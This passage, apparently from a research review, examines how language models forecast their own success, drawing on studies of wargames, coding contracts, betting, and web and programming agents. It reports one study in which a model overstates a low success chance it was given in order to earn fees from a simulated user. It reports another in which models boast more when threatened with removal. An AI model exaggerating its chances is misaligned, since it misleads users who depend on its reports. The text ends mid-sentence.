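| Llama 3.1 70B, answering directly | 47% | 0.51 | 0.19 |
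| GPT-4, answering directly | 60% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, writing out its reasoning first | 59% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3, writing out its reasoning first | 63% | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| o1 | 72% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| o3 | 83% | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| People | 69% | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Program simulating random moves | 57% | 0.43 | 0.39 |
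| Program searching many moves ahead | 91% | 0.06 | 0.89 |

(R² is the share of the variation in perfect-play payoffs between games that the estimates account for.)

GPT-4 did about as well as a program that simulated games between two players moving at random. Most of the reasoning models, listed in the table from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5, did much better. GPT-5's average distance of 0.15 amounts to 7.5 points of expected score. But DeepSeek-R1 barely improved on DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that had written out its reasoning, so training a model to reason did not guarantee a good estimate.

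Perfect play is also an odd standard for a win forecast, because a forecaster has to predict how the actual players will play, including itself if it is one of them. Tic-tac-toe is a draw if both sides play perfectly, yet games between small children often have a winner. In a harder game, the first player may have a forced win that no beginner would find, so a forecast of 100% based on perfect play would be far too high for two beginners.

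From GPT-4 to o1 and o3, OpenAI's models judged games more as a perfect player would, and their judgements also moved closer to people's. GPT-5's judgements were closer still to perfect play but further from people's. Collins and colleagues could instruct o3 to judge games more as a perfect player would, but they had more trouble getting GPT-5 to judge as a novice would. GPT-5 may therefore be worse at forecasting games between novices, but this isn't proven, because the comparison was with people's estimates rather than the results of games.

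The experiment shows that some reasoning models of 2025 could estimate chances fairly well in small games with fully stated rules. If such a model overrates its own chances in a similar game, the main reason is unlikely to be a general inability to assess games. Researchers could check this by asking about each game twice, once as in this experiment and once after telling the model that it will play first against a copy of itself. Any difference between the two average estimates would come from the model being one of the players.

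### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a dispute over territory. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games, all of which had a winner. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

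Payne asked the models to forecast the opponent's next move, and they rated their confidence in that forecast as high, medium or low. The models also assessed how well they predicted the opponent, judged the opponent's honesty and reasoned about their own thinking. None of the answers that Payne lists is a probability of winning, so the study has no win forecasts to score.

The forecasts of moves can be scored. Payne numbered the options from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and hid the numbers from the models.

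| Model | Average error in points | Average of actual move minus forecast | Forecasts within 50 points | Games won against other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 4 of 12 |

The models that forecast more accurately won more games, which Payne takes as a sign that the models' reasoning affected their decisions. With only three models, however, the rankings by accuracy and by wins would match by chance one time in six.

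The errors are also hard to compare between models because the options are unevenly spaced. Steps between conventional military actions are 10 points apart, while many nuclear steps are 100 or more apart. A forecast of border incursions counts as accurate even if the opponent launches an all-out conventional war (50 points higher), but a forecast of a nuclear threat counts as a miss if the opponent makes a limited nuclear strike (100 points higher). A model whose opponents escalated further would tend to have larger errors. GPT-5.2 escalated most in games with a deadline, and Gemini played ten of its 14 games under one, compared with six of 14 for Claude.

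The simulation also included random accidents, which sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (725 points), and an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war. If Payne scored forecasts against the moves after accidents, even forecasts that always matched the opponent's intended move would have been a little too low on average.

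The direction of the errors matters more for win forecasts. A player gains territory by escalating further than its opponent, so one that expects too mild a move from the opponent will tend to overestimate its own position after the turn. GPT-5.2 made this mistake on average, which Payne calls an optimism bias. Gemini made the opposite mistake, and Claude's errors nearly cancelled out, so the three models had no shared bias towards optimism. Payne also reports an "optimism bias" of 135 to 179 points for all three, but that figure averages only the forecasts that were too low, so it would be positive for any forecaster who ever guessed too low.

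The models often described themselves sensibly, but these descriptions did not reliably change what they did. GPT-5.2 wrote in one game that it could calibrate its uncertainty but had not turned this into better predictions, and Payne considers its self-assessments accurate. Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast only a threat before GPT-5.2 carried out a strike.

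One remark comes close to a win forecast. On turn 11 of 12, Claude led by 3.98 in territory, with 5 needed for outright victory, and wrote that it was "close to total victory". It expected GPT-5.2 to do no more than stage a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 made a strategic nuclear threat and won. Claude's forecast of this move was 600 points too low, but one loss from a strong position isn't enough to show that its optimism about winning was unjustified.

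The results suggest that good win forecasts would have been difficult to make, because Claude's and GPT-5.2's records in games without a deadline were a poor guide to their records in games with one. Against other models, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one.

### People who predicted their own wars

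*Overconfidence in Wargames* (Johnson and colleagues, 2006) is the best-known experiment in which people forecast their own success in a war game. Players were overconfident on average before the simulated conflict, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident and more aggressive than women. The link between overconfidence and attacks is a correlation, so a third factor, such as a taste for risk, could have produced both.

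Political scientists care about such forecasts because they may help to explain wars. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a later paper on overconfidence in war, starts from the puzzle of why two rational states would fight a damaging war when both should usually prefer a bargain that reflects their relative power. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. If each correctly puts its chance of winning at 50%, each expects to gain 40 from war, so an even split, worth 50 to each, is better for both. But if each puts its chance at 70%, each expects to gain 60, and no division of the 100 can satisfy both.

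More generally, two states cannot reach a settlement that satisfies both when their forecasts of winning add up to more than 100% plus the combined costs of war, measured as a share of the prize. In the debates, the models' opening forecasts averaged 72.9%, or about 146% for a pair. If two states held those forecasts about a war and acted on them, they could settle only if the combined costs of the war were at least 46% of the prize.

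Payne's models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and they chose the next mildest, a return to pre-crisis positions, in only 6.9% of their moves. High win forecasts would explain this apparent reluctance to settle, but so would the instructions. One scenario included a warning that the country would lose its allies if it backed down, and another included a warning that defeat would end the government. A leader who believed those warnings might refuse to concede even with a poor chance of winning. In one game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory throughout.

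## How wording, rewards and stakes change the forecast

The warnings against backing down in Payne's scenarios may have made the models think they were more likely to win, or may only have made a losing fight seem worth continuing.

An instruction, a prize or a penalty can change a model's estimate of its chances, the number it states, or its decision to play. Suppose a model thinks it has a 60% chance of winning a game, and says so. A large prize might make it study the position more carefully and lower its estimate to 50%. If a confident number would attract a backer, it might say 80% while still estimating 60%. If losing carried a large penalty, it might keep both its estimate and its statement at 60% but refuse to play. A researcher who sees only the stated number can't tell whether the model changed its estimate or exaggerated it, and a researcher who sees only the refusal can't tell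 whether the forecast changed.

These distinctions assume that a model has an estimate separate from the number it writes. Researchers can test this only indirectly, for example by telling the model its true chance of winning or by checking whether its choices fit the numbers it writes.

### Accepting or declining paid work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their own success at coding tasks. The models had no opponent, so these were not forecasts of winning. They tested Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

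In the first experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems and separately tried to solve them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

The prompt warned that a model might later have to solve a problem it had claimed it could solve, and that failing would be a very costly mistake. The models were still overconfident. The warning may have reduced their overconfidence, but the researchers didn't test the prompt without it.

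In the second experiment, a model saw a coding contract, stated its chance of success, and accepted or declined. Correct code earned $1, incorrect code cost $1, and declining earned nothing. If the chance of success is *p*, accepting earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 dollars on average, so a risk-neutral model should accept whenever *p* is above 50%.

Suppose a model is offered a contract that pays it $1 if it wins and costs it $1 if it loses. It puts its chance of winning at 65% when the real chance is 40%. It accepts because it expects to gain 30 cents, but it loses 20 cents on average. With an accurate forecast, it would have declined.

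A larger penalty could correct this decision without correcting the forecast. If success pays *R* and failure costs *L*, accepting breaks even when the chance of success is *L*/(*R* + *L*). With a $1 reward and a $3 penalty, that chance is 75%, so the model that forecasts 65% would rightly decline, even though it would still overestimate its chances by 25 points. Barkan and colleagues kept both amounts at $1, so their experiment doesn't show how models respond to a change in stakes.

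Each model received nine contracts in a row and could see the earlier ones. It learned whether its code was correct only if it had accepted the contract. The researchers used 512 sequences, one for every possible arrangement of solvable and unsolvable tasks across the nine contracts, so half of the contracts were solvable. On average, a model that accepted everything would earn nothing, and one that predicted its success perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract.

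Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far too many contracts at first. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half, and its profits had risen. Its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate and stayed above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, did worse than all the Sonnets.

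The extra profit came mostly from declining more often, and only a little from better forecasts. Suppose a model accepts 98% of the tasks it can solve and 85% of those it can't. It earns 6.5 cents per contract on average, which is half the difference between the two rates. If it becomes stricter and accepts 70% and 30% respectively, it earns 20 cents, even if it is no better at telling which tasks it can solve.

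Barkan and colleagues attribute the strictness to *risk aversion*, meaning that a loss counts for more than an equal gain. If losing a dollar counts twice as much as gaining one, accepting a contract breaks even at a two-thirds chance of success instead of one half. A risk-averse model that overestimates its chances may therefore accept about the right number of contracts, because the two errors partly cancel.

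The models may also have declined contracts because the prompt told them to decline any on which they weren't confident of success. A model following that instruction might decline at a 60% chance of success without being averse to risk. Varying the payoffs would help separate the two explanations, since a model with a fixed idea of "confident" would keep the same threshold when the penalty changed.

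### Learning from results

The prompt also told the models that accepting a contract and failing showed overconfidence, but every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models failed to learn fully from experience, but eight contracts might not be enough to correct the whole error. If a model's initial forecast of 80% rests on the equivalent of ten earlier tasks, eight of them successful, then four successes and four failures should lower it to 12/18, or 67%. GPT-4.1's forecast barely moved, which is stronger evidence of a problem.

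The results a model saw could also be better than its success rate over all contracts. If a model can complete half of the contracts it is offered, and it accepts 70% of those and 30% of the rest, it will succeed on 70% of the contracts it accepts. It never learns that it would have failed most of the others. To estimate its overall success rate, it would have to allow for the contracts it declined.

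The choice of tasks may also explain some of the initial overconfidence. The researchers drew equally from 271 tasks that all the models in the original group had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model that knew only the make-up of this pool would have estimated its chance of success at 58%, and would have looked eight points overconfident because only half of the sampled tasks came from the solved group.

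In a third experiment, ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on longer programming tasks, taking up to 70 actions per task. After every action, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The prompt said that the researchers were evaluating the accuracy of these estimates and not the model's success, which gave the model a clear reason to be honest. All ten were still overconfident.

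The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnets' forecasts rose quickly on tasks they later solved, but also rose, more slowly, on tasks they later failed. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others. Confidence can evidently grow without an opponent or a contest, since the Sonnets' forecasts rose in much the same way as the debaters' had.

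### Betting with invented money

Todasco's pilot study, in which three models bet on other models' answers, also included runs without stakes. In those runs, the models only predicted whether each of six other models would answer a question correctly. The models saw the results after each round in both kinds of run.

| Round | Correct without stakes | Correct with stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 75.3% |
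| 2 | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.2% |
| All rounds | 79.1% | 81.5% |

The overall difference of 2.4 points is weak evidence that betting helped. Each condition had 5,400 predictions, but they came from only nine runs, and a difference at least this large would arise about 9% of the time if betting had no effect. The bettors improved by about 12 points over the four rounds, compared with three for the others. Nearly half of the extra improvement comes from the bettors starting out worse, before either group had seen any results.

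Much of the improvement may come from predicting success for strong models and failure for weak ones. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22% and 38%. Always predicting this way would have been right 86% of the time, better than the average in either condition. The predictor expected the four strong models to succeed on every question in six of the nine betting runs, compared with two of the nine runs without stakes. It also predicted success for the two weak models about 30% of the time when betting, compared with 48% without stakes.

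The predictions themselves therefore changed, but the invented money may not have been the cause. In the betting prompt, Todasco also described the model as an expert gambler, told it to maximise its balance, and reported that balance after every round. The other prompt described the model as a careful forecaster. To isolate the effect of the stakes, Todasco would need to keep the role and the running score the same in both conditions.

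Only the bettors had stakes, so the study can't compare stake sizes between conditions. Predictions with stakes from 1,001 to 10,000 units were right 76% of the time, and those with stakes from 10,001 to 40,000 were right 89%. But bettors could also afford larger stakes in later rounds, when they were more accurate. The starting bankroll allowed an average stake of at most 6,667 in the first round, and the average bankroll of 4.3 million allowed about 28,700 by the last. Stake size must still have predicted accuracy apart from the round, because the 170 largest bets were right 99% of the time, well above the accuracy in any round.

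### Overstating a known chance

An exaggerated report is easiest to identify when the model already knows its true chance. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a language model its true chance of succeeding at a task in a game with a simulated user. The model told the user whether this chance was high or low, and she then either paid it a fee to do the task or did the task herself. The model received the fee even if it failed, but a failure could make her less willing to hire it in a second round.

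The researchers told the model that its chance of success was either 85% or 15%. It reported a high chance on 98% of the tasks where it was told 85%, but also on 56% of those where it was told 15%. A poor estimate of its own ability can't explain the exaggeration, since the researchers had given it the true figure.

The model also responded to the size of the reward. The researchers varied how much the immediate fee counted compared with the fee in the next round. When the immediate fee counted for less than about 46% of the total, its weight made little difference. Above that level, the share of 15% tasks on which the model exaggerated rose by 12 to 16 percentage points. The reward changed the chances the model reported, even though the true chances it had been given stayed the same.

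The paper also proves that fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium of the two-round game. If the user believed every report, she would blame a failure after a high report on bad luck, because even tasks with an 85% chance of success sometimes fail. The language model could then exaggerate without losing her trust. In many cases, the model exaggerated less than the theory predicted, partly because it underestimated how likely the user was to hire it.

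Exaggeration makes a high report much less informative. If the two kinds of task were equally common and every model reported as this one did, a high report would mean a 60% chance of success on average, instead of 85%. In the experiment, 60% was also the break-even point for hiring the model, so the user would gain almost nothing by acting on a high report.

Arghal and colleagues also tested the model on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chance of being right. When asked directly, it gave an average confidence of 82% and answered 73% of the questions correctly. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 10 points to 19, and the difference between its average confidence in right and wrong answers fell from 29 points to 14.

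Here the game could have changed the model's estimates as well as its reports, but the earlier test, where the chances were known, makes exaggeration the more likely explanation. Either way, subtracting a constant from every report would correct the average but wouldn't restore the lost separation between right and wrong answers. The researchers calculate that a user who trusted the model's reports would lose 68% of what she could gain from an honest model. Most of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the model exaggerated.

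The debaters in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment had no comparable reason to exaggerate, even when their bets were public, because they weren't rewarded for appearing confident. A chess program that had to convince a sponsor to enter it in a tournament would be much more like Arghal's model.

### Boasting under competition

Competitive wording can also make a model sound more confident, but this doesn't show that its forecast has changed. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 work on the same tasks in a group. In the competitive version, they told the models that only one could win, by having an evaluator adopt its proposal, and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another language model scored the texts for "puffery", meaning grand claims that nobody could verify.

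| Task | Ordinary discussion | Competition | Competition with comments from a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays | 0.50 | 1.80 | 1.14 |
| Research proposals | 0.74 | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| Factual search | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The competitive wording roughly quadrupled boasting on the factual task and more than tripled it on the other two. Comments from a judge who assessed the proposals on their merits reduced boasting, but not to its original level. The prompt introduced the single winner, the evaluator and the threat of removal together, so the study can't show which mattered most.

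Boasting scores don't measure how likely a model thinks it is to win. With four players and one winner, calibrated forecasts would average 25%. A model that gives itself a 10% chance might still praise its own proposal extravagantly, because it wins only by persuading the evaluator, and it would then get the same boasting score as if it expected to win.

In another version of the contest, where the models voted to eliminate one another, o3 won 57% of the essay contests and Claude Opus 4 won 4%. An accurate forecaster would have given these two models very different chances. Ma and colleagues did not ask for any forecasts, so they can't say whether the models knew how much their chances differed.

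The surviving models also expressed a stronger wish to win as the rounds went on. Even a rise in their forecasts would not have been confidence escalation, because the remaining players' average chance of winning rises from 25% to 50% as the field shrinks from four players to two.

### Bets that contradict stated confidence

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* found a mismatch between models' bets and their stated confidence. It tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would reach a certain revenue. Each model stated its confidence in one request and bet up to $100 at the market's odds in another.

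The best side to bet on depends on the market price as well as the probability. If a model forecasts an 80% chance of an event and the market price implies 60%, the model should bet that the event will happen. Under the Kelly rule, it would stake (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or half, of its money. If the market price implies 90%, the model should bet against the event, even though its forecast is still 80%.

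In every condition tested, each model bet on the side implied by its stated confidence at most 79% of the time. In many conditions, the GPT models chose the wrong side more than half the time. When asked to follow the Kelly rule, most models placed bets that were further from the best ones than a bet of zero would have been.

The models saw the market price only when they bet. They could have learned something from it, but that can't explain why they switched sides. If a model starts at 80% and moves part of the way towards a market price of 60%, its estimate stays above 60%, so it should make a smaller bet on the same side.

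Confusion about the task is a better alternative explanation. A model might back the likelier outcome whatever the price. The researchers first checked the models' understanding with a fair coin priced at 25% or 75%, and all but one model chose the right side every time. But neither side of a fair coin is likelier, so this check wouldn't catch a model that always backs the likelier outcome on other questions. The published prompt for the Metaculus questions also included only one worked example, a bet that an event would happen, which may have encouraged models to bet that events would happen.

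A model still tended to bet on the same side whether the prompt asked it to maximise its expected money or to follow the Kelly rule, so the bets were not random. It may have formed one estimate when asked for its confidence and another when asked to bet, in which case neither estimate alone would show what it believes.

Two other tests in the paper gave less extreme results. Models that could search for an answer to a trivia question generally searched more when they were less confident, but the relationship was far from perfect. Models were also somewhat more likely to keep an answer when challenged if they were more confident in it. When three small models had to add a confidence percentage to their answers, their willingness to change an answer matched their confidence better if the researchers measured confidence by how often a model repeated the same answer. The improvement was close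 to zero if they measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to "true" and "false".

Barkan and colleagues found much closer agreement between stated chances and decisions in their contracts experiment. Nearly all of a model's decisions fitted a rule of accepting when its stated chance was above a threshold and declining when it was below. But the model wrote its chance and its decision on the same line, so it could easily make the decision fit the chance. The researchers also chose the threshold that best matched each model's decisions, which favours models that nearly always accept. If a model accepts 95% of contracts for reasons unrelated to its forecast, a threshold of zero still predicts 95% of its decisions correctly.

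The two studies are compatible because a model may act on a forecast it has just written but not on the one it would have given in another conversation. Asking for a forecast just before a decision could make the model's behaviour more consistent without making the forecast more accurate.

### Stakes on a model's own victory

Ma and colleagues ran the only one of the five studies with a contest that the models themselves could win, but they did not ask for forecasts.

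| Study | What the model judged | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | Its own success at coding | The past results it could see |
| Todasco | Other models' answers | Whether it placed bets |
| Arghal and colleagues | Its own success, reported to a paying user | The weight of the immediate fee |
| *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* | World events, and its own answers | Whether it stated confidence or acted |
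| Ma and colleagues | Nothing as a probability | Whether the prompt described a contest |

None of these studies tested whether changing the prize for winning a game, or the penalty for losing it, affects a model's forecast of its own victory. Prasad and Nguyen asked models to forecast their chances of winning debates, and telling the models that their chance was 50% sharply lowered those forecasts. However, the debates did not vary a prize either.

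Chess would suit such an experiment. A model could play an engine of similar strength for a small prize in some games and a large one in others, and forecast its chance of winning each time. The researcher could reward the forecasts separately with a proper scoring rule. The prize would then affect which forecast earned the most on average only if it changed the model's chance of winning. A higher forecast for a larger prize would therefore be justified only if the model played better, which the researcher could check by comparing how often it won at each prize.

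The rewards would need careful design because the model can affect the result it predicts. Suppose the forecast earns one point minus its Brier penalty. A model with a 60% chance of winning expects to earn 0.76 points from an honest forecast, but it could earn a full point by forecasting 0% and losing on purpose. A prize for winning removes this incentive if it is worth more than 0.4 points. In general, the prize must exceed 1 minus the chance of winning, so one point is enough for any player with some chance.

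The researcher could also charge an entry fee in some games and let the model decline to play. If a higher fee made it decline more often while its forecasts stayed the same, the fee would have changed only its willingness to play. To check for exaggeration, the researcher could tell the model its record against the engine and reward it for sounding confident, as Arghal and colleagues did with their simulated user.

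## Why the forecasts lean toward success

An experiment with prizes could show whether a prize affects a model's forecast, but it wouldn't explain why forecasts are too high when there is no prize, as in the debates.

Several explanations are possible, and each predicts something that researchers can check:

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model has no record of its past results | Showing it a record, or training it on one, should correct the forecast |
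| Its training rewarded confident answers | It should have been less confident before that training |
| It favours text that it wrote itself | It should be less confident when the same text comes from someone else |
| It thinks only about how it could succeed | Asking it to look for ways to fail should lower the forecast |
| It neglects its opponent | The excess should disappear in tasks without an opponent |
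| It has a usual answer, such as 70% or 75% | The forecast should hardly change with the difficulty of the task |
| It acts mostly where its belief is too high | The excess should disappear when it can't choose where to act |

More than one of these explanations may be true, and the last can make even unbiased forecasts look overconfident. Suppose every contest is an even match, and a model forecasts a 70% chance of winning for half of them and 30% for the other half. Its forecasts average 50%, as they should. If it enters only the contests it rates at 70%, it still wins only half of them. This selection probably contributed to the one correct capture in 62 that Joshi counted, because the model chose which pieces to capture. It can't explain the overconfidence in the debates, because the researchers chose those contests and counted every forecast.

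### Removing the opponent

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks that had no opponent. One copy of a model wrote a patch (a set of changes to a program), and other copies estimated the chance that it would succeed. Some copies made their estimate before seeing any attempt, some after reading the finished patch, and some after reading it with instructions to look for bugs.

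| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the attempt | Estimate after reading the patch | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All nine sets of estimates were too high on average, and each had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. The ordinary reviewers, who read the patch without looking for bugs, overestimated by 34 to 55 points, compared with 23 points for the opening forecasts in the debates. Failing to consider an opponent therefore can't be the only cause of overconfidence, though it could still add to it in a contest.

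Telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates by 12 to 15 points, as we would expect if models normally think too little about how they could fail. In one case, a reviewer gave a one-line change to a library catalogue an 85% chance of working, but the change failed. Another reviewer, told to find problems, had noticed that a different part of the program would leave the new information out of its replies, and gave the change a 25% chance.

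But an instruction can lower estimates without helping a model tell good patches from bad ones. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 for patches that didn't, so subtracting a constant would have had about the same effect. Gemini's fell by 5 points for working patches and 18 for failing ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The instruction may have helped these two models tell the patches apart, but with so few tasks the differences could be due to chance. In the debates, asking models to consider how the opponent could win also left most of the overconfidence in their opening estimates.

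### Why confidence fell in searches

The debaters' forecasts rose from 73% to 83%, but in long web searches, confidence fell. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, research difficult questions using up to 80 searches and page visits, and state their confidence at every step. Their confidence averaged 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the answers were correct.

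The agents were therefore 46 points too confident halfway through and 34 points too confident at the end. These gaps almost exactly match the expected calibration errors that Li and colleagues report, 0.463 and 0.342. They can match this closely only if confidence was too high in practically every bin, not just on average.

One likely reason for the fall is that the agent can tell when a search has failed. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, 87% of attempts included at least one explicit change of direction, with an average of 8.5 changes. In one attempt, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different searches. After it found a likely candidate, its confidence rose to 85% and eventually 95%, and its answer was correct.

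A model in a debate gets little evidence that its case is failing. The judges give no verdict until the end, so the only such evidence is the opponent's speech. The model writes a reply to that speech before making its next forecast, and in doing so produces more reasons why it should win.

The lack of an opponent probably isn't what made the searchers' confidence fall. Barkan and colleagues' Claude Sonnet agents had no opponent either, and they became more confident as they worked on programming tasks. On similar tasks, Kaddour and colleagues showed copies of a model an unfinished attempt and found that confidence fell as the attempt progressed. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, the average estimated chance of success dropped from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini, and from 58% to 17% for Claude, below Claude's actual success rate of 27%.

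Barkan's agents judged their own work, while Kaddour's reviewers judged someone else's and were told to consider signs of confusion. Either difference could have made the reviewers more doubtful. But their estimates did little to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, since the averages for the two groups stayed within five points of each other. Claude's estimates fell further on the attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points).

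The searchers' final confidence was much more informative, with an average AUROC of 0.85, while no signal that Li and colleagues tested exceeded 0.60 halfway through. For correct answers, final confidence was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of the attempt, and for incorrect answers it was 6 points lower.

These changes are hard to reconcile with the 12-point fall in the overall average. If 31% of answers were correct, a 15-point rise for correct answers and a 6-point fall for the rest would raise the average by about half a point. The figures may come from different samples, or confidence may have been unusually high at the halfway point. So the evidence that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by the end is stronger than the evidence that it fell overall.

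### Removing the self

Models can also forecast contests they have no part in. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 World Cup matches about a day before each one. The models searched the web and then gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw. The researchers compared these with probabilities from bookmakers' odds, after removing the bookmakers' margin.

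| Forecaster | Most likely outcome was correct | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.471 | 11.6 points |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 0.473 | 11.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.483 | 6.8 points |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68.3% | 0.471 | 9.7 points |
| Bookmakers | 68.3% | 0.469 | Not reported |

(This Brier score adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so a forecaster that always gave each outcome one third would score 0.667.)

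The models nearly matched the bookmakers, and all four were underconfident. The outcome they thought most likely happened more often than they predicted, by up to 12 percentage points on average. The bookmakers' odds were underconfident too. For instance, teams whose odds implied about a 62% chance of winning won 78% of the time. Over 104 matches, the share of correct top picks has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so favourites may have done unusually well in this tournament, rather than the models usually being too cautious.

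Taking part in a contest may not be why models judge it less well, because the forecasts differ from those in the debates in other ways too. For example, the models could look up bookmakers' odds. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast and ChatGPT in 92%, and every model's probabilities for a win by the first-listed team had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the bookmakers'. Gemini mentioned the odds in only 12% of its forecasts, but it could still have picked up the same opinions from match previews.

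In the football forecasts, each model had to give three probabilities that added up to 100%, so it couldn't give both teams a 70% chance. In the debates, each model forecast only its own chance of winning, and the two forecasts didn't have to add up to 100%. The football teams also had long public records, and the models forecasting their matches were more than a year newer than the ones debating.

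Just before forecasting, the models also had not written several pages arguing that one of the teams would win. To isolate the effect of taking part, researchers would have to ask the same model to forecast the same contest in the same format, once as a player and once as an observer.

### A usual answer

Models' stated chances of success vary less from study to study than their actual success rates. The debaters' opening forecasts, GPT's and Gemini's estimates for their finished patches, and the web searchers' confidence halfway through all averaged between 73% and 77%, while the success rates ranged from 22% to 50%. A model that always forecast a 75% chance of success would produce much the same results. It would look more overconfident on harder tasks because its success rate would fall while its forecast stayed the same.

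Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found this pattern in models from 2024. Llama-3-70B answered 90% of high-school biology questions correctly but only 31% of expert chemistry questions. Judging by the reported calibration errors, its average confidence fell only from about 90% to about 81%. The researchers suggest that the model's reasoning goes mostly into working out an answer, so it falls back on a typical confidence level.

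They therefore asked models how many of ten questions they could answer, without having them answer any. Compared with answering the ten questions first and then estimating the score, this reduced the average calibration error across nine subjects and levels from 25 points to 15 for Llama, from 39 to 14 for Claude 3 Sonnet, and from 18 to 13 for GPT-4o. (The paper's table of averages swaps the figures for Claude and GPT-4o, but the individual results show which is which.)

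Part of the improvement probably came from lower estimates overall. On college biology, where Llama got about 90% of the questions right, its calibration error rose from 5 points to 17 because its estimates were now too low. Asking before the task doesn't always lower the estimate. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99% before the programming tasks and 77% after it read the patches.

The usual forecast also differs between models. An untrained Qwen model Hathidara tested forecast exactly 50% at the start of each of 64 tasks when it always gave its most likely reply. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports large, consistent differences in average confidence between six frontier models. For five of them, however, confidence in an answer was either unrelated to whether it was correct or tended to be higher when it was wrong.

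A habit of giving the same number can't explain all of the debate results. The models lowered their opening forecasts by nine points when they learned that they faced a copy of themselves, and raised their forecasts by ten points during the main debates. They may start from a usual number and adjust it too little, but that doesn't explain why they adjusted upward during a debate.

### Training that rewards confidence

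Many developers refine a language model with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The main model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident answers, the main model will learn to sound confident.

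In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor answers that express more confidence. They gave the reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even when people had rejected the answer. The researchers also compared two small models before and after training on human preferences. The models' confidence scores were spread out before the training and mostly near the top afterwards.

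In one study, researchers trained reward models to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Compared with ordinary training, this reduced one Llama model's calibration error on school mathematics problems by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

Their second remedy left the reward model alone and added a bonus to the reward:

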